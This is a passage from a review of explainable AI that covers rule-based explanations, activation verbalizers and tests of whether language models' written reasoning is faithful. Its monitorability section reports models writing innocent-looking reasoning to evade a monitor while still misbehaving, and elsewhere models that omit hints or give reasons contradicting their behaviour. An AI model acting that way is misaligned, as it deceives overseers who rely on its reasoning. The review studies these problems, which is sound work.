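*Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (2019) extends the 2017 design. It argues that the knowledge base has to emerge from the network itself, since otherwise it won't reflect what the network learned. It also proposes using the knowledge base to constrain the network.

Many later systems solve the problem differently. A network or language model supplies the symbols, and the rules make the final decision. The argument then comes from the process that made the decision, although the symbols may still come from an opaque model.

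*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, a system that classifies images and explains its decisions with rules. It records which pattern detectors in a trained network's last convolutional layer respond to each training image, and learns rules from these records. At first the rules refer to the detectors only by number. Once the detectors have names, a rule might classify an image as a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink. The system can print the rules behind each decision, but they become much harder for people to follow as their number grows.

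*A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks* (2026) uses 19 fixed rules to grade the condition of a sewer pipe from 14 kinds of defect. *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) describes a system for checking suppliers' bids, in which a language model scores whether each requirement holds. A layer of rules combines the scores into a decision and returns those scores as the explanation.

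A program with clear rules can still reach a wrong conclusion if the symbols it is given are wrong. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) tests a system for Dutch insolvency law, in which a language model judges each legal criterion and a symbolic program works out whether a transaction can be undone. In one of the ten test cases, when the language models could consult five earlier documents, all three wrongly found it unproven that the debtor knew the transaction would harm creditors. The program applied its rules correctly to that finding and therefore reached the wrong verdict.

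A symbol can also have the wrong meaning. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) warns that such systems can predict accurately even when their symbols stand for unrelated concepts. Suppose the lender trains a network to produce the two symbols but corrects it only when the final decision is wrong. Because the risk rule requires both symbols, the network could swap "missed payments" and "high debt" without changing any decision. A man with large debts and a perfect payment record would then read that he had missed payments. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives a way to check, before anyone uses a system, whether its rules allow such a mix-up.

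Some designs also address Clancey's complaint about missing support. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a language model turns legislation into rules and cites the clause behind each one, and a separate program applies the rules. A person can trace a decision back to the law, though not to the reasons for the law. If the language model cites no valid clause, the system looks for the most similar source text, which may not be the text the model used.

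*Neural Reasoning Networks* (2024) describes a network built from logic, in which each unit is a weighted "and" or "or". A program writes the explanation by working through the units that produced the prediction, so the explanation's symbols and argument both come from that process.

### Explanations from language models

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating from the text so far how likely each possible next token is. It produces explanations in the same way. If a lender uses a language model, the source of the explanation for a loan decision depends on whether the decision or the explanation comes first in the text, and on which model made the decision.

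When the decision comes first, the model writes "refused" and then, if someone asks why, adds a paragraph about debts. That paragraph can't have influenced the decision. The model can still use activations from the earlier text when writing it, but nothing forces it to report how they contributed to the decision. The explanation therefore comes from a second process, even though the same network runs both.

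In a *chain of thought*, the model writes its reasoning before its answer. For example, it writes that half the applicant's income goes on debts and that she has missed two payments, and then writes "refused". The model uses this text to calculate the decision, so the written reasoning can be part of the process that produced it. It is rarely the whole process, because most of the calculation, including the internal reasoning that Gurnee and colleagues found, takes place in activations that never appear as words.

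**Another model made the decision.** The lender keeps its network and has a language model write a letter from the network's decision and some feature attributions. The explanation comes from a second process, and the letter can't be a better guide to the network than the attributions are, unless the language model happens to guess correctly.

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) trace the history of AI explanation from MYCIN to language models and note that chains of thought improved performance on complex tasks. Improving performance is a different purpose from giving people a true account of a decision.

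MYCIN could list the rules it had used but not the reasons for them. A language model can readily explain why tetracycline is bad for children or why lenders worry about missed payments, because its training text contains many such explanations. But it keeps no record like MYCIN's history tree showing how it reached a particular decision.

### Putting activations into words

Researchers have also trained models to describe what is happening inside a language model. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's method, LatentQA, uses examples that each consist of an activation, a question and an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the steps:

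1. A language model writes a prompt that should give the target model a certain trait, such as a goal or persona, and also writes a question and answer about that trait.
2. Researchers run the target model on the prompt and record its activations.
3. They train a second model, the *verbalizer*, to answer the question from the activations.

Researchers hope the verbalizer will then answer questions about activations from new prompts. One of the method's main difficulties is that it may not do so reliably, since it learned from invented examples.

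*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains models on a wider range of tasks and tests them on tasks very different from those in training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out a problem with such tests, which is that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. In the loan case, it could recover the words "two missed payments" and guess that they caused the refusal, as anyone reading the form might.

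*Natural language autoencoders*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, don't need a set of correct answers about the activations. They consist of two models:

activation → verbalizer → English description → reconstructor → approximate activation

The closer the final activation is to the original, the better the description has preserved the original's contents. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. Using exact copies of the target for both parts made training unstable, so researchers first train them on summaries Claude wrote of the text before each activation.

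*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the descriptions contain information that the target model doesn't give when asked. One task uses English essays by people with nine different native languages. The researchers asked the model Qwen3-8B to identify the writer's native language from either the essay or descriptions of four to eight activations from the essay. They did the same for other attributes. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request, the model was more accurate with the descriptions. The activations evidently contained useful information, but this doesn't show that the model would use it to make a decision. For example, an activation may contain an applicant's postcode even if the postcode doesn't affect the result.

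*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and found that an autoencoder still worked after the model it described was lightly trained further. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. A bank that adapted a public language model to lending might therefore be able to use an existing autoencoder.

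A description can be false even when the reconstruction made from it is good, because the part that writes the description and the part that reconstructs from it can develop a private code in which false wording still helps. In an artificial test where the truth was known, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found gaps of 0.30 to 0.80 between the share of statements that counted as grounded and the share that were true.

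All these methods use a second process to produce the explanation from the deciding model's own activations. The result usually describes one moment in the calculation. A lender that learned an activation represented "unreliable borrower" would still have to work out what produced that activation and whether it led to the refusal. Under the 2017 definitions, the description is a symbol from a comprehensible system, and a reasoning engine could take it as input.

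### "Explanatory AI" and conversation

Meske and colleagues use the name "Explanatory AI" for systems meant to help people understand a recommendation and act on it. Explainable AI, as they describe it, mainly addresses the question "How did the model arrive at this output?", whereas Explanatory AI addresses "Why does this make sense?" For example, a nurse whose system recommends a new dose might see that kidney function contributed +0.15, but she needs to know why the change is medically sensible. The two can be used together, as when a loan officer keeps the feature attributions for the regulator and gives the applicant an explanation in ordinary language.

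Meske and colleagues interviewed six AI experts and six nursing staff in German home care to find out what people wanted. They also observed the nursing staff at work. The nursing staff preferred explanations that sounded like advice from a colleague, and would tolerate more detail on quiet evening shifts than at busy times. None of them wanted to know how the algorithm worked, which is understandable when they have a job to do, but an applicant who suspects discrimination has a better reason to ask. The study produced design principles and mock-ups rather than a working system.

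Some of the experts worried that explanations would drift away from the model until nobody knew where the information came from. Meske and colleagues respond by separating five qualities of an explanation: whether it is *plausible* to its user, *faithful* to its source, *factually true*, *valid* by professional standards, and useful for *action*. They allow an explanation to omit details but never to invent reasons, which is a stricter and clearer standard than Besold and Uckelman's idea of sufficient truth.

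An explanation's source depends on what the system is explaining. If the system explains another model's decision, the source is that model, and the factors the explanation presents as decisive must actually have been decisive. If it explains a subject rather than a decision, the source is the evidence it draws on. Explanatory AI is therefore a broader category than the explanatory systems Doran and colleagues had in mind, and it could include a medical tutor that makes no decisions.

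Conversation is a large part of the proposal, because people can ask about whatever a first explanation left unclear. MYCIN's "WHY" and "HOW" allowed a limited form of this. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built EMCEE, which answers free-form questions about heatmaps and other explanations of image classifiers. In each of five rounds, they had a model that handles text and pictures write 2,000 practice conversations, removed answers that a detector marked as false, and trained the model on the rest.

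In a study of 60 people, those who talked to EMCEE gained more understanding than those who talked to the original model or only read about the explanations. In a separate test, the detector classified 79.5% of statements correctly, so some false answers probably remained in the training data.

EMCEE is also a second process. Its prompt includes a description of the classifier and an example explanation, and it answers from these and from what it has learned. It can explain what the colours on a heatmap mean, but it can't reliably tell an applicant whether paying off her car loan would have changed the result, because it would have to run the altered form through the lender's network.

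### Whether language models meet the 2017 definition

Doran and colleagues ask for "a line of reasoning that explains the decision making process of a model", using features of the input that people understand. A fluent language model can easily write a line of reasoning about such features, such as debts and missed payments, rather than weights. Today's language models would meet the definition if it concerned only the form of the output.

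The harder requirement is that the reasoning explain how the model made its decision. A paragraph written after the decision may not do this, even if it is sensible. A chain of thought is more likely to, since the model uses it in reaching the decision, but it explains the decision only to the extent that the decision depended on it.

The 2017 paper gives limited support to the objection that language models don't really reason, or that they have no knowledge base for an inspector to read. Its design includes an explicit knowledge base, but its definition doesn't require users to be able to see it. Anyone who rejects a language model's explanation because it comes from a second process should also reject the reasoning engine's, since the engine deduces a refusal from two symbols without access to the network's calculation.

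The definition is therefore more useful when applied to particular explanations than to language models in general. A model could meet it when rejecting one applicant, if its chain of thought determined the result. The same model could fail it with the next applicant, if the rejection was due to a postcode that does not appear in its explanation. Both applicants might receive the same letter, so neither could tell which kind of explanation she had received.

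## Whether a generated explanation is true of the system

The fourth lender's letter gives the applicant's two missed payments and her heavy debts as the reasons for the refusal. An experienced loan officer would probably accept those reasons, whether or not the lender's system used them.

### Convincing and true are different properties

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper's example of plausibility without faithfulness is a program trained to imitate explanations written by people. The training rewards text that resembles a human explanation but does not compare it with the model's calculation.

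They think a convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome when the stakes are high. A judge who reads a false reason for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may rely on it, whereas a judge given no reason at least knows that one is missing.

The difference between faithful and plausible explanations resembles Miller's distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. Martens and colleagues likewise distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "Why am I not credit-worthy?" *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a similar warning from the researcher Camburu that a correct argument for an answer has nothing to do with how a model arrived at it.

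Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because a person who knew the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with the right answers, since a faithful explanation of a wrong decision has to include the wrong reasoning.

They also reject better human decisions as evidence that an explanation is true of the system. In a hypothetical example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and trust the right answers more often, even though none of the highlighting reflects what the model used.

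*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue. A lender that kept rewording its letters until customers stopped complaining would be pursuing plausibility, perhaps without intending to deceive anyone.

### The postcode test

An inspector who can run the lender's system can check the letter by submitting forms that keep the applicant's income at 30 thousand but change the other entries.

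| Missed payments | Debt ratio | Postcode | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | The applicant's | Refused |
| 0 | 0.1 | The applicant's | Refused |
| 2 | 0.5 | A different one | Approved |

The refusal in the middle row does not by itself prove the letter false. The system might have had two sufficient reasons for refusing her, such as her debts and an income below 35 thousand, and the letter would then be true but incomplete. The approval in the last row rules this out, because someone with the same income, debts and missed payments gets the loan. The letter is plausible but false, since those facts were not enough for a refusal and a better record would not have prevented one at her postcode.

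The inspector needs to think of changing the postcode, though she doesn't need to see inside the system. If she had varied only the features named in the letter, she would have learned that something was wrong, but not what it was.

Researchers run similar checks on language models. *Position* (2026) describes one that changes the factors in the prompt that a model's written reasoning presents as decisive, then checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model proposes an edit that should reverse its prediction, and the researchers run the edited input to see if it does. They separately measure how small the edit is and how much it overlaps with the evidence that people marked as relevant. It is sensible to keep these measures separate because agreement with people is closer to plausibility.

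### Hints missing from the reasoning

Another way to change an input is to add something that shouldn't affect the answer, then check whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment of this kind by Turpin and colleagues on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models often went on to choose that position even when the answer there was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for that answer without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

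Those models are now old, and developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and others tested two of these. They asked each model the same question with and without a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the change, so a complete explanation would mention it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

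These rates depend heavily on the test. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a rate below 20% from the same research, presumably because the reasoning mentioned some kinds of hint less often than others. Barez and colleagues also report a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same reasoning training. Training for reasoning seems to have helped, but DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 39% in one study and 59% in another.

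*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a stricter design to collect examples of reasoning that leaves out a known influence. It adds the hint "I think the answer is [correct answer] but I'm not sure" to a question. It keeps a case only if the model was wrong without the hint, was right with it, and never referred to it in the reasoning. Only three cases failed the last condition.

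Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A short text can't describe everything in a large calculation, and leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the text false. For some models, more than half of the flagged chains of thought counted as faithful under other tests. Giving models more computation when they answered raised the share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint could affect the answer through the written reasoning, for example by influencing which steps the model wrote.

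This is a good reason not to call every omission a falsehood, but it helps the lender less, because the omitted postcode decided the case. A letter can reasonably leave out a factor that moved the score slightly, but if it leaves out the only factor that mattered, it wrongly explains why she was refused.

### Altering the written reasoning

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can edit it and let the model continue from the edited text. If the fourth lender's system worked this way, an inspector could change "two missed payments" to "no missed payments" in the reasoning without changing the form. If the model still wrote "refused", the statement about missed payments had little influence on its decision.

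Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12, and its answer stays the same after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors instead of deleting steps, to test whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next. It concludes that the role of the reasoning depends on how hard the task is.

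Some discrepancies are visible without any editing. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives the long side of a triangle as 16, then adds up the sides using the correct length, 13, with no mention of a correction. The steps as written do not lead to the final answer, so some of the calculation must have happened outside them.

The editing tests can mislead in both directions. A network may have several routes to the same answer, and when an edit blocks one, another can take over. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the deleted step was unused in the original run. A changed answer isn't conclusive either, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model may behave unpredictably when continuing from it.

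Even when all the reasoning is removed, the effect on a model's performance is hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, because the extra tokens allowed more computation. A model that does worse without its chain of thought may therefore be missing that computation rather than the content of the reasoning.

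*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important individual reasoning steps seem to a reader with how much they affect the output. It also cites research on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps producing steps long after its answer is settled. These steps may be correct and easy to follow yet have no effect on the answer.

### Comparing the text with the network

Researchers can also trace the features inside a model and compare them with what it wrote. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, giving it a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to that answer.

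Researchers asked a language model to add 36 and 59. Part of its calculation resembled a table lookup, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. This explains well how to add the two numbers, but it doesn't describe how the model added them.

This is the most direct of the tests, because it can reveal what the model did, not just that the text is wrong. It is also the most laborious. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a method meant to automate part of the work. VERITAS describes the model's internal state at each token of the reasoning, and a classifier learns from these descriptions to detect where the text and the computation diverge. The method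 generalized to other datasets and types of model. The descriptions are themselves generated explanations, so somebody has to check them too.

### Counting how often an explanation predicts correctly

Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would ever pass every faithfulness test. An explanation is shorter than the calculation it describes, so it loses information and must be wrong for some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

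*Counterfactual simulatability* is one such measure. It is the share of altered cases in which the output implied by an explanation matches the system's real output:

score = number of matches / number of altered cases for which the explanation implies an output

If the letter implies an output for eight variants of the applicant's form, and six of those match, it scores 75%.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this score *simulation precision* and applies it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. The explanation was accurate about Morocco, but it would mislead a reader into expecting the same answer about pork belly, which GPT-4 said was not hard to find.

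On yes-or-no questions like this, the models' explanations scored between 77% and 84%, compared with about 50% for guessing. To check the measure, the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen. The score fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure does detect bad explanations.

Overall, chains of thought were no better a guide to the model's behaviour than explanations written after the answer. On these questions, GPT-4's chains of thought scored 81.1% and the explanations it wrote after answering scored 83.9%.

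The researchers also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. A lender could not have identified its accurate letters by asking staff which ones sounded right. Both models are several generations old, but this result is the clearest evidence that plausibility and faithfulness can differ in practice as well as in principle.

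### How a false letter can score 75%

The score depends on which altered cases the tester chooses. Suppose the lender's system refuses everyone with the applicant's postcode and approves everyone else, while the letter blames her debts and missed payments. An inspector tries eight variants:

| Debts and missed payments | Postcode | Variants | Letter implies | System's output | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
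| Bad | The applicant's | 4 | Refuse | Refuse | 4 |
| Good | Different | 2 | Approve | Approve | 2 |
| Good | The applicant's | 1 | Approve | Refuse | 0 |
| Bad | Different | 1 | Refuse | Approve | 0 |

The letter matches six out of eight results although it is wrong about the cause. Most of the variants with good records also have a different postcode, so predictions based on the false reason are usually right. If each row had two variants, the letter would match four out of eight, no better than random guessing.

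A score also needs something to compare it with. A person who knew only that the applicant had been refused might predict "refused" for all eight variants and be right about five. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much an explanation adds:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Here, the inspector's accuracy rises from 62.5% to 75%. That is 12.5 of the 37.5 points available, a gain of one third.

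Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For each pair, a model decided one case and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted its decision on the second case, with and without the explanation.

The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with normalized gains between 11% and 37%. For the models with the largest gains, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Gains were much larger for diabetes cases (42.8%) than for moral dilemmas (6.0%). Using the models' chains of thought instead of their explanations led to the same conclusion. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar comparison in which both people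 and models made the predictions, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, much as the postcode test changes the postcode, it swerved into the men, contrary to its stated principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

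Such cases were not typical. In the income-prediction task, changes to education and occupation were more often behind misleading explanations than changes to sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts, and are not hiding a social bias.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to tests like these because a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so a failed prediction may be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this mattered for two of their models. Someone who always knew the most likely answer could have achieved a normalized gain of 77.8% for one and 91.0% for the other, but the explanations achieved about 35% for both. Chance therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

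More seriously, the gains may not reflect faithfulness at all. When Mayne and colleagues swapped each explanation for one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family). The drop appeared in every family they tested, and they read it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the unrelated model's explanations were about nine-tenths as useful, so most of the benefit came from something other than self-knowledge. The models may use similar criteria, in which case the unrelated model's explanations were largely true of both. Or sensible reasons may be correlated with the real ones, as with the letter that scored 75%.

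Drawing the altered cases from real data makes this harder to sort out, because features often go together in real data, and the inspector discovered the effect of the postcode by separating them. Mayne and colleagues use real data to avoid the impossible patients and incoherent forms that spoiled some earlier tests. A lender would need both real cases and cases constructed to separate the features.

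### What makes written reasoning informative

Much of the recent research is about *monitorability*, roughly how well someone can tell from a model's reasoning or actions whether it is doing a particular thing, such as causing harm. This is less demanding than faithfulness because a monitor only needs some sign of the behavior in the text, not a full account of the decision. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better with access to the chain of thought than with actions alone, and that longer chains were typically more informative.

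In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two indirect signs of whether a model's written reasoning includes what mattered to its answer. They looked at how different stages of development affect how much a model can do without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning has less need to write down what mattered, and one with more control over its text could more easily leave things out.

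Silent ability improved when the base model predicted text better and when the network's design changed in some ways. Control could increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call both signs imperfect, but together they suggest that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with more silent ability. Recent models solve more without visible reasoning than earlier ones did.

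Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports on an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. This stage improved monitoring in all three tested models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. In models without such damage, the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. But text can predict an answer without stating its cause, as the false letter did in six of eight cases, so a model trained this way would still need the other tests.

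Whether a generated explanation is true depends heavily on what training rewards. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and others in which training penalized a model whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. A lender might get a similar result if it trained its system to write letters that its compliance department approved of.

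### Whether faithfulness is too much to ask

Barez and colleagues accept that an explanation can be useful without matching the model's calculation. In their medical example, a model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, but explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument against the patient and accept the diagnosis on its merits, so the explanation provides the justification a doctor needs. But it wouldn't help anyone find out when the copying goes wrong, and a justification of this kind wouldn't answer the refused applicant, who asked how the system had treated her.

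Other researchers argue that on hard problems the chain of thought is part of the calculation. If a model can't solve a problem without intermediate steps, the steps it writes are more likely to be the ones it uses. This argument is persuasive for long proofs or elaborate plans but offers little reassurance about lending, because a decision based on four form entries is probably easy enough for a model to make before it writes anything.

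Barez and colleagues argue for expecting more of a machine's explanations than of a person's, even though people also give false accounts of their own decisions. Human experts face cross-examination, documents and licensing rules, they argue, whereas people often accept a chain of thought without any check. They add that training can lead models to separate what they write from what they compute, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts. An inspector using the postcode test can rerun a lender's system with a new address as often as she likes, but she can't ask a loan officer to forget the applicant and judge the case again.

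### Consequences for the explanatory level

The fourth lender's letter does not make the system explanatory under Doran and colleagues' definition, however well it reads. The letter is still a set of symbols emitted with the output, so the system is at most comprehensible for this decision.

The results also count against Besold and Uckelman's condition that an explanation should leave the user satisfied. Satisfaction is probably closer to plausibility than to truth, so an explanation might need to satisfy the user to be useful, but the user's satisfaction is not evidence that the explanation is true.

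Developers often don't check whether a generated explanation is true of the system. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from April 2024 to June 2025, using excerpts from each. It classified 21.7% as relying on the written reasoning as an account of how the model worked. The share was 14 of 35 among medical papers and 3 of 13 among papers in law and finance. These classifications come from an AI system reading excerpts, and the law and finance sample is tiny, but they suggest that this reliance is common in fields where mistakes could do serious harm.

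Barez and colleagues want anyone who presents a chain of thought as an explanation to test it and publish the result. A useful report from a lender would show how accurately someone can predict its decisions on altered applications with and without its explanation letters, and how those decisions change when features the letters never mention are changed. Without that last test, an applicant could spend a year paying off the debts cited in her letter, only to be refused again because of her address, which the letter didn't mention.

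## Whether people understand what they are given

Even if the fourth lender's letter describes its system accurately, the applicant may misread it, and a loan officer may find it so convincing that he overlooks a mistake. An inspector can test the letter's faithfulness by comparing it with the system, but testing whether it helps anybody requires experiments on people. In some such experiments, people did worse with an explanation than without one.

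### Michie's criteria

The standard that Besold and Uckelman took from Donald Michie is the last of three criteria for machine learning that he proposed in 1988, each stricter than the one before:

- A program meets the *weak* criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data.
- It meets the *strong* criterion if it also gives its hypotheses in symbols, such as written rules.
- It meets the *ultra-strong* criterion if it also teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then does better than someone who studied only the data.

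The third lender's network meets the weak criterion, and the second lender's formula meets the strong one. Nobody can tell just by reading the formula whether it meets the ultra-strong criterion, because that depends on who else reads it. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) interprets Michie's idea of intelligibility as a relation between a system, its message and the person who receives it. Michie suggested in 1982 that people have a "human window", set by the brain's limits on memory and calculation. A system can calculate in any way, provided that its message fits inside the window.

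Baskar and colleagues count an explanation as intelligible if the person confirms it, refutes it or performs better because of it. In one of their examples, a program used a chest X-ray to rule out Covid, partly because it rated clouding of the lungs as unlikely. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation didn't mention a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. The explanation therefore counted as intelligible, although the radiologist thought it was wrong. Michie's ultra-strong criterion is harder to meet because it requires the person to perform better.

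### A comprehension test for programs

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), knew of no earlier attempt to test a system against the ultra-strong criterion. The main obstacle was that nobody had a measure of how well people understand a program, so they adapted the reading comprehension tests that schools use:

*C*(*S*, *P*) = the mean accuracy with which people from population *S* classify new cases, after studying program *P* briefly and without seeing it again

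They call this quantity *comprehensibility*. It is a test score, unlike the third level of the 2017 scheme, although Besold worked on both papers. Two related scores allow Michie's comparison. *C*(*S*, *E*) is people's accuracy after studying only a set of examples *E*, and *C*(*S*, *M*(*E*)) is their accuracy after studying the program that a learning method *M* produced from those examples. The method meets the ultra-strong criterion if the second score is higher.

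Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a missed payment, a debt ratio above 0.4 or an income below 20 thousand, but has never written these rules down. Four trainee loan officers study 20 past decisions for five minutes, then decide ten new applications. They match the lender on 5, 6, 6 and 7 applications, so *C*(*S*, *E*) is 24/40, or 0.6. A program works out the three conditions from the same 20 decisions, and four other trainees study those conditions instead. They match the lender on 8, 9, 9 and 10, so *C*(*S*, *M*(*E*)) is 0.9 and the program has improved accuracy by 0.3. If it had produced a long formula whose weights the trainees soon forgot, they might have scored 0.5, which is lower than the 0.6 from studying the examples.

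The trainees' scores depend only on how well they reproduce the lender's decisions, so the scores would be just as high if the conditions were unfair or did nothing to identify people who repay.

### Family trees and imaginary chemistry

In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave students short logic programs about family relations. One program defined X as "p" of Y if X is "p1" of someone who is p1 of Y, and defined fathers and mothers as p1 of their children. So p means grandparent. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then John is p of Harry.

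Here "p1" is an *invented predicate*, the kind of helper concept a learning program may create to shorten its rules. It means "parent", but its name doesn't show this. The researchers varied whether the programs included this helper and whether the names in them were ordinary words such as "mother" or codes such as "q2". They analysed answers from 78 cognitive science students with some training in logic programming. Each student answered seven questions on each of four relations.

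Ordinary words made the programs easier to understand, but the unnamed helper generally didn't, even though it made some of them shorter. It may have helped with the great-grandparent program, which needs twice as many rules without it, but the effect was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.09). It also appeared only when the program used codes and the students did not have to name the relation until after the questions. Students who worked out what a relation meant answered more questions correctly, though finding the questions easy may also have helped them name it. A lender could similarly shorten its rules by inventing a category such as "risk type 4", but an applicant would have to work out what it meant.

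The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. It disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about imaginary chemicals, so that students couldn't rely on what they knew about families. Of the 22 students who first tried to find the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The researchers left that student out of the scores:

| Students | What they had studied | Average score out of 7 |
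|---|---|---|
| 21 who had looked for the rule | Examples only | 1.76 |
| The same 21 | Rules learned by a program | 5.24 |
| 21 others | Rules learned by a program | 4.33 |

Practice might explain part of the first group's improvement, but not the score of 4.33 among the other students, who had not taken the test before. The learning program had taught people something they couldn't find for themselves, and Muggleton and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. But the rule was easy to apply once the students had it, and they all had a good background in logic, which a refused applicant may lack.

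### When a correct explanation does harm

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) compares the scores of people who learn by themselves with those of people who also receive an explanation. It calls the explanation beneficial if the second group scores higher and harmful if that group scores lower.

Researchers tested this with the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. A program learned how to win in one, two or three moves, and they turned its rules into words and pictures. They recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose initial scores were middling. Half of those 58 received explanations during training.

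The explanations made no difference in positions that a player could win in one move. For wins in two moves, people with explanations did better than those without (*p* = 0.028). For wins in three moves, their performance fell after they received the explanations (*p* = 0.005), although the strategy was correct.

Ai and colleagues account for this with a *cognitive window* that has two limits. One is on how much a person can learn. They treat learning as a search through possible sets of rules, and calculate the number of possible sets of *n* rules as

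*m*<sup>*n*</sup> × *p*<sup>(1 + *j*)*n*</sup>

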